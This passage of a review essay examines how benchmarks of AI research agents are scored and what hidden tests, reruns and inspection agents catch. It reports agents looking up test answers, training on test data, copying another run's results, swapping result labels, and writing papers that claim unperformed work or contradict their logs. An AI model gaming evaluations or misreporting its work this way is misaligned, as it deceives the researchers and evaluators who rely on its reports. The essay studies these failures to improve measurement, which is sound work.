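An agent that submitted the baseline unchanged would score 0.95 on the first scale and 0 on the second, so the first scale mostly measures how good the starting code was.

*AIRS-Bench* uses a logarithmic scale based on the distance from a perfect score. Going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining error. A result s becomes −log₁₀(distance from perfect), and the benchmark then rescales these values so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best published result gets 1. In the example, the agent is 0.19 from perfect, which becomes 0.721, and the published method is 0.16 from perfect, which becomes 0.796. If the worst agent had an accuracy of 50%, its value is 0.301, and the agent's score is:

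(0.721 − 0.301) / (0.796 − 0.301) = 0.85

The score depends heavily on the worst agent's result. If that agent had reached 80% instead of 50%, the same 81% would score only 0.23. The score also becomes infinite if an agent gets everything right and the published method did not.

MLS-Bench uses a nonlinear scale on which matching the reference scores 0.5, which leaves room for agents that do better. The next table applies all four scales to the same results. Its MLS-Bench scores assume a scale that runs from the baseline's 80% to 100%.

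| Scale | Baseline unchanged (80%) | Agent (81%) | Published method (84%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the published result (ResearchGym) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Share of gap closed (MLRC-Bench) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Logarithmic, worst agent at 50% (AIRS-Bench) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Reference set at one half (MLS-Bench) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

The share of the gap closed is the most natural measure of improvement, but it can take extreme values when the gap is small. On ResearchGym's time-series task, the published method beat the baseline by only 0.015, about as much as the baseline's own results varied, so the agent's winning run would have closed 940% of the gap. On the category-learning task, the gap was 1.3 points and the agent finished 6.3 points below the baseline, so it would have closed −502%. Across the primary measures of all five tasks, the agent's best runs average 0.79 as a ratio and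 −570% as a share of the gap. Four of the five runs did worse than the baseline, which the 0.79 doesn't show, and a single task accounts for most of the −570%.

The same problem affected MLRC-Bench's ranking. Google's gemini-exp-1206 came first, closing 9.3% of the gap on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last with −5.2%. Claude's average was negative because it scored −94.7% on removing training data. Without that task, Gemini would average 9.9% and Claude 9.7%. Gemini's average also depends heavily on one task, since it closed 43.1% of the gap on rainfall and an average of only 3.7% on the others. These models are old, but a single task can distort newer models' averages in the same way.

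No scale fixes this, so a benchmark should also report how often the agent beat the baseline and give the raw results for each task. A strict pass rule, like the one in FrontierCS 2, avoids averaging but discards information about near misses.

### Raising a score without a better method

The simplest way to raise a score is to repeat a run until it scores well by chance, as both agents in InnovationEval did. Evaluators can raise scores the same way. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues report the best of eight attempts, so their 9.3% doesn't show how the agent typically performs.

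An agent can also tune its method on the test data. Suppose it tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80% and checks each on the same 1,000 test examples. Chance moves each result by about 1.3 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 82.4% if the errors were independent. This 2.4-point gain would vanish on new data, but it is larger than the improvements that several of the published methods in ResearchGym made over their baselines. In practice the gain would be smaller, because similar settings tend to fail on the same examples.

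*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which the way a final submission was chosen affected agents' results on Kaggle competitions. Picking the submission from the same set by test score instead of validation score (its score on data set aside for comparing methods) raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

An agent can overestimate its results even without seeing the test data. If it chooses its own validation data and measures its own results, an easy sample or a bug can make a poor method look excellent, and the agent will then build on that method. To test this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data splits in advance, hid the answers and scored every attempt in a separate software environment. They also kept some data aside for choosing the final submission.

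| Average percentile among human competitors | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent measures its own results | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden, fixed evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agent kept improving for three days with hidden evaluation, but without it, two extra days brought no improvement. Choosing the final submission with the search data worked almost as well as choosing it with untouched data, so the agent had not simply overfit to the search data. The stagnation without hidden evaluation probably came from noisy and inconsistent measurement. Reliable scores can therefore improve an agent's research as well as the benchmark's accuracy.

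The most direct way to cheat is to edit the grader, for example to count wrong answers as right. Benchmark builders can prevent this fairly easily. In MLRC-Bench, agents may change only the folder that contains their method. The evaluation scripts are read-only, and agents can't see the test data while developing their method.

### What hidden tests, reruns and inspection catch

Hidden test data reveal when an agent has tuned its method to the visible examples, but they do not help if the answers are public elsewhere. On an AIRS-Bench task about financial reports, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, extracted the answers and matched them to the questions. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a best published score of 0.78.

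The team discovered this by reading all of the agent's code. The agent had beaten the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks, but only six of those wins were clean. The other five had problems of varying seriousness:

| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | Looked up the test answers |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Trained on data that included the test set |
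| Writing code | Used a model that had probably trained on the benchmark |
| Two tasks on comparing sentences | Used models that already specialised in a closely related task |

The last two cases are debatable, because a researcher with a practical problem might sensibly choose the same models. Including them would raise the number of wins from six to eight. The six undisputed wins were real improvements of 6% to 29%, though they came mostly from standard competition techniques such as combining several models.

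Rerunning an agent's code on a fresh machine shows whether it works and produces the results the agent reported. But a rerun with the same random seed may reproduce a lucky result exactly, so evaluators need new seeds to detect luck. A rerun also cannot expose a program that simply prints the expected numbers. PaperBench may be vulnerable to this because its judge does not see the source code when it grades a result. A second check that compares the results with the code would catch such programs.

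For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues built an inspection agent, a language model that checks each finished run for cheating. It reads the logs, the history of saved versions and the changes to files, looking for signs such as edits to the evaluation code or suspiciously perfect results. To test it, the team planted known forms of cheating in trial runs and revised the inspector's instructions until it detected them.

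The team's checks uncovered two clear cases, both involving Claude Code. In one, the agent copied another run's results. This was easy to detect because the log contained the command that copied the files and the agent's stated intention to use them. In the other, which was harder to detect, the agent combined the best scores of two incompatible configurations on the image-matching task, where it also swapped the labels on two other results. The combined scores came from real experiments and no grader had been altered, so an inspector had to compare the reported table with the settings behind each number.

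An inspection agent is itself an LLM judge and can make the same kinds of mistakes. Testing it on planted cases shows that it can recognise tricks its builders thought of, but not how often it misses new ones. Human inspection is more dependable but slow. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study, two people checked each of the 117 papers, and they looked mainly at whether the numbers and references were genuine, because anyone can verify that.

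## From benchmark scores to research ability in general

Even an uncontaminated, correctly graded benchmark score can come entirely from problems that somebody has already solved. Treating such a score as evidence of general research ability assumes that success on those problems carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows. Comparing the benchmark tasks with researchers' work gives a first indication of how safe this assumption is. Several teams have tested it more directly by giving agents open questions.

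### Which research activities the tasks cover

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks to see which ones a machine could do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) applies this approach to researchers at frontier AI companies. The standard US database of occupations was too vague. For example, it lists "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as part of a computer researcher's job. Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks in six categories, with a rating of how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (from start to finish with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the compilers' opinions, and the compilers expect that they have missed some tasks.

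One category is operations, which includes catching problems in a training run as they emerge, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping models available to users. Paper-based benchmarks test monitoring only on small training runs. In ResearchGym, for example, the agent waited eight hours on a run that had crashed. These benchmarks involve no large clusters or users.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more coarsely into finding and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The table below splits these stages a little further and shows what each kind of paper-based task requires of an agent.

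| Activity | Replication | Withheld method | Prediction and judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Thinking of an approach | Supplied | Tested | Tested only if the model proposes ideas |
| Choosing which approach to try | Supplied | Tested | Tested |
| Deciding what evidence would settle the question | Mostly supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Building and running experiments | Tested | Tested | Not needed |
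| Interpreting results | Tested against a known answer | Mostly reduced to a score | Not needed |
| Dropping a failing approach | Rarely needed | Partly tested | Not needed |
| Managing large training runs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

When benchmark builders choose a source paper, they also decide the research question and most of what would count as an answer. EXP-Bench is a partial exception because its agents must design experiments, but it grades those designs against the ones in the source paper.

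A withheld-method task requires an agent to give up on ideas that don't work. But the agent can count on some method succeeding, so it never has to consider whether the question itself is bad.

These gaps would matter less if models that had the tested skills also tended to have the untested ones. A school can test a few parts of mathematics and infer the rest, because students who are good at one part tend to be good at the others. This may not hold for AI systems because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can check success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing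 a new research direction. A model could therefore excel at the parts of research that a program can check and remain mediocre at the rest.

### Shadow evaluations of two unpublished papers

A direct test of research ability needs questions whose answers the agent can't look up and graders who can judge an answer without a reference solution. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses unpublished papers to meet both requirements. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

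The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. "Personas" is about whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights. "TabPFN" is about models that make predictions from tables of data without retraining for each table. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes markedly less accurate on new data, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

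Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits, and open web access. It could also request reviews of its drafts from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts. Nine of the 11 team collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

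The papers' authors rejected both results.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both reviewers thought the agents had started well, with ideas much like the reviewers' own early ones. The problems began when the agents tested those ideas. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and rejected each on little evidence. It then argued that no such alarm was possible and spent the remaining days on a paper of negative results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

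The Personas agent made the opposite mistake. It had set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods, but it got some positive results from the first within five hours and never tried the other two. The reviewer, David Africa, found its choice of traits arbitrary. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait in their output.

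In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. Both also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified their papers.

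Kirgis and colleagues sort these problems into five failure modes: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and forgetting instructions. The last two also appear on ordinary benchmarks. In RECLAIM, for example, agents left most of their computing budget unused. The first three concern decisions that are mostly already made for the agent in a paper-based task, so a high score on such a task would not have predicted them.

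### Objections and replies

Two papers is a very small sample. The 12 collaborators surveyed beforehand gave an agent's paper a median 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). By the usual 95% interval, no successes in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. The grades are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail at such questions. The logs are more informative because they show how the agents failed, and the same faults had appeared in two earlier trial runs.

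The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-wrote the evaluation, and members of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this, and reply that the papers were too weak for bias to have decided the outcome. They also released the full reviews so that readers can judge them. Some of the faults, such as breaking the page limit and using artificial data where real data existed, are not matters of taste. Grades from experts who didn't know who wrote the papers would still be stronger evidence.

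The scaffold may also have limited the model's performance. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about the study, pointed out that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. OpenClaw also had a bug that made the TabPFN agent lose its context 14 times. The bug probably wasn't decisive, because the Personas agent lost its context only five times and did no better overall.

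As a further check, the team reran the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding a real dataset of the right kind, but its experiments were also too small and it produced no new method. It also managed its budget badly, though in a different way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone explains the failures, but both scaffolds are general-purpose, and one designed for research might still do better.

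Nobody has tested how human researchers would do in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents didn't use all the resources they had, and that the reviewers objected more to which experiments the agents chose than to how many they ran. The agents also had to submit a paper, so an agent that found nothing worth publishing could not say so and stop. Newer models have come out since the study, and the team plans to repeat it with some of them on more papers.

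### Follow-up papers that nobody has written

A larger test replaces the authors' overall grade with a list of conditions that a scientist sets in advance. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each would have to establish. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the conditions, then runs the experiments and writes the new paper.

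Some of the 15 directions have a numerical goal, such as making a method work with fewer random samples. About half are exploratory. One of these is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so the agent must decide which experiment would answer the question. Only three directions are in machine learning, and the others come mainly from physics, chemistry and quantum computing.

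Nine agents wrote a paper for each direction, which gave 135 papers. An LLM judge then checked each paper, its code and its logs for integrity, completeness and success by the scientist's standard. None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were that the paper claimed work the agent had never done, didn't match its code, or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. Only three agents passed the integrity check on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. (The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which may have helped that agent.)

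These results seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Claude Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The same model failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 of its papers. Different standards may partly explain this. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, whereas a paper fails Lee and colleagues' check if it breaks a single rule, even through carelessness, for instance by including a number that nobody can trace to a log. The scaffolds also differed. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false results before they reached the final paper.

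The overall pass rule is equally strict, and small risks of failure add up over its many conditions, as they do over the steps of a replication. So the zero result is evidence that agents don't yet produce complete and trustworthy follow-ups, but it doesn't measure how far short they fall. The agents' behaviour is easier to interpret. They checked their own work too leniently, persisted with approaches that weren't working and reduced the scope of the task without being asked. The shadow evaluations had shown similar habits in only two models.

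### Helping with a project that is already under way

Most researchers who use AI ask it for one step, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a draft, rather than handing over a whole question. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built from such requests in researchers' recorded sessions with agents. Each task restores the project's files as they stood when the researcher made the request, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. The agent learns from a summary which earlier decisions still apply. A run succeeds only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has about 16 on average.

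In one task, two agents each got a broken training script running again. One met all 20 requirements. The other met 16, because it had departed from the method in a reference paper in the project folder by changing how the program handled coordinates and calculated errors. Someone who checked only that training ran would have passed both.

GPT-6.1 Sol completed 66.2% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56.9%, and the other five models each completed fewer than 40%. Three of those five would have scored about 69% if the checklists had covered only the requested output and general good practice. The checklists also included requirements from the project's history and files, which lowered those three models' scores to between 28% and 40%.

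Some of that drop is automatic, since adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can only lower the pass rate. But the extra items also separated models that had scored about the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 were 0.4 points apart on the shorter checklist and 11.6 points apart on the full one. Paper-based benchmarks mostly start from a clean, prepared workspace, so they would miss this difference.

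ARE-bench also provides some evidence on whether models that are good at one research skill are good at others. Kimi-K3 ranked third of the seven models on coding requests and last on writing, so a benchmark of coding alone would have ranked the models differently from a benchmark of writing alone. Every model's three hardest stages included experimental design and execution. All 75 tasks begin with a researcher who knows what to ask for, so they do not test whether a model can choose a research question either.

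### Why ScientistTwo succeeded

ScientistTwo, the system that beat published methods on 86 of 107 problems, looks like a counterexample to these failures. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Measure of success | Starting point | What decides success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo | Supplied | Published method and code | A language model compares results with the paper's | 86 of 107 |
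| InnovationEval | Supplied | Strong baseline | Measured gain, checked by people | 15% of the published gain at best, without memory of the method |
| Into the Unknown | A number to improve in some tasks | Original paper, code and data | A language model applies a scientist's conditions to the paper and logs | 0 of 135 |
| Shadow evaluations | Left to the agent | Question and background | The paper's authors | 0 of 2 |

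Agents probably do much better when they are given a measure of success. ScientistTwo could try several ideas and keep whichever scored best. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as a good result, and they went wrong in deciding it. But InnovationEval also supplied a measure, and its agents made little progress unless they remembered the answer.

Starting from a working method should also help, because a small change can be enough to beat it, but that can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues' agents had the original paper and code, and some of their tasks also set a numerical goal, yet no paper passed on those tasks either. Lee and colleagues set stricter conditions. Each follow-up paper had to meet every item on a scientist's list and agree with its own logs, whereas ScientistTwo's results only had to beat the published ones in the opinion of a language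 model.

The follow-up papers failed under an automated judge, while human reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers about equal to the accepted ones. The reviewers' criteria may explain this difference better than whether the reviewers were human or automated. A reviewer who asks whether a method beats the previous one can approve a paper that would disappoint someone who wanted a particular question answered.

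Other differences remain untested. ScientistTwo has a scaffold designed for research, and its builders chose problems with reproducible results. None of the teams has run it on a shadow-evaluation question or asked the researchers who wrote its source papers to grade its work. A useful experiment would give one system two versions of the same unpublished question, one with a dataset and a measure of success and one without either, and have both a program and blinded experts grade the results. If success fell sharply only in the version without a measure, that would be good evidence that scores on ordinary benchmarks don't carry over to open questions.

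### High and low scores in safety decisions

A company applying its safety framework may use a high score to argue that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, or a low score to argue that it has not. These arguments need different evidence.

A high score on paper-based tasks doesn't establish general research ability, for the reasons above. A company that assumes it does may add safeguards earlier than necessary. A misleadingly low score can be more dangerous, because the company may release a capable model without the safeguards it needs. The model may have failed because of its scaffold, as o1 did in part on PaperBench, or because evaluators gave it too little time. Kirgis and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote clearly better papers with reasoning on than off. They also mention that the maintainers of PostTrainBench, a test of improving small language models, had to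 prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time ran out.

The model being tested may also be weaker than the one the company uses. Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues did not use it in the main experiments. A low score from the restricted version would be weak evidence about the unrestricted one. A company that cites a low score as evidence of limited research ability should show that it tested the most capable version of the model with several scaffolds and a generous budget, and that someone read the logs to find out why it failed.

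Developers now use paper-based scores more to advertise models than to make safety decisions. Qwen reports that its Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only variant. Lin and colleagues object that even a score this close to the maximum leaves much untested. OpenAI no longer uses PaperBench in its 2026 system cards, and it also leaves out some relevant evidence from actual use. When it launched GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said the model had helped train a smaller one and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this isn't in the 81-page system card.

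Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is based on the pace of AI progress rather than on a benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the July 2026 version of the company's policy, a model crosses the threshold when two conditions are met. Capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

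METR looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, takes the findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Outsiders can't fully check the findings, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

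A doubling of speed is compatible with agents that can't do open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI does 60% of the work 100 times faster, and people still choose the questions and interpret the results at their old pace. Research as a whole then goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.46 times as fast. An agent could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold with engineering skill alone. But engineering skill alone could not make research more than 2.5 times as fast, even if AI did that 60% a million times faster.

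### Why these abilities are becoming harder to measure

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. METR updated its estimates in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

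Rapid progress makes measurement harder because models outgrow the available tasks. By the spring, they had nearly outgrown METR's earlier task set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, so METR had often estimated how long they take a person instead of measuring it.

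The human times are uncertain even when METR has measured them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%. If the recorded human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that a given model can do a week's work.

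The other difficulty is that models' remaining weaknesses are in work that no program can check. In one of the judgement tasks in METR's update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Human graders are slow and don't always agree. In TASTE, experts' first scores for research proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance. A benchmark of judgement therefore needs many experts, and its score is still less precise than a count of passed tests.

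### What would connect scores to research output

For Cronbach and Meehl's employer, a correlation between test scores and job performance was enough. The equivalent for AI would be a correlation between models' benchmark scores and their contributions to real research. A good test would compare models available at the same time and check whether those with higher scores were also more useful to researchers. A simple comparison over time would not be enough, because benchmark scores and the pace of AI research have both been rising and would correlate even if they were unrelated.

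The available data suggest a wide gap between benchmarks and practice. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their own staff use AI (Google's are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the horizons are extrapolated from a general index of benchmark performance and the companies' tasks may differ from METR's in more than realism. But if it is even roughly right, a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to the length of project that a researcher can safely delegate.

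Chan and colleagues propose several measures of what AI does inside companies. A randomised trial, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. The small trial on reproducing papers with CORE-Bench's agents used this design but covered a narrow task. Surveys of staff are cheaper, but people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Records of how researchers spend their time, or of how a company divides its budget between staff and computing, avoid this problem but can change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together.

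Epoch AI's task list could help connect benchmark scores with records of how researchers use AI agents. Companies could sort their usage records by task and report, for example, how often researchers accept an agent's experiment code and how often they follow its advice on what to try next. If models with higher replication scores proved more useful for writing code but no more useful for choosing experiments, the scores would be valid for the first task but not the second.

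A company could also run its own trial by randomly assigning incoming research requests to several models with known benchmark scores, concealing which model did the work, and recording whether the researchers were still using the result a month later. Requests that leave the approach open would be the most informative, since benchmarks cover them least. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of it confidentially to governments or outside auditors.
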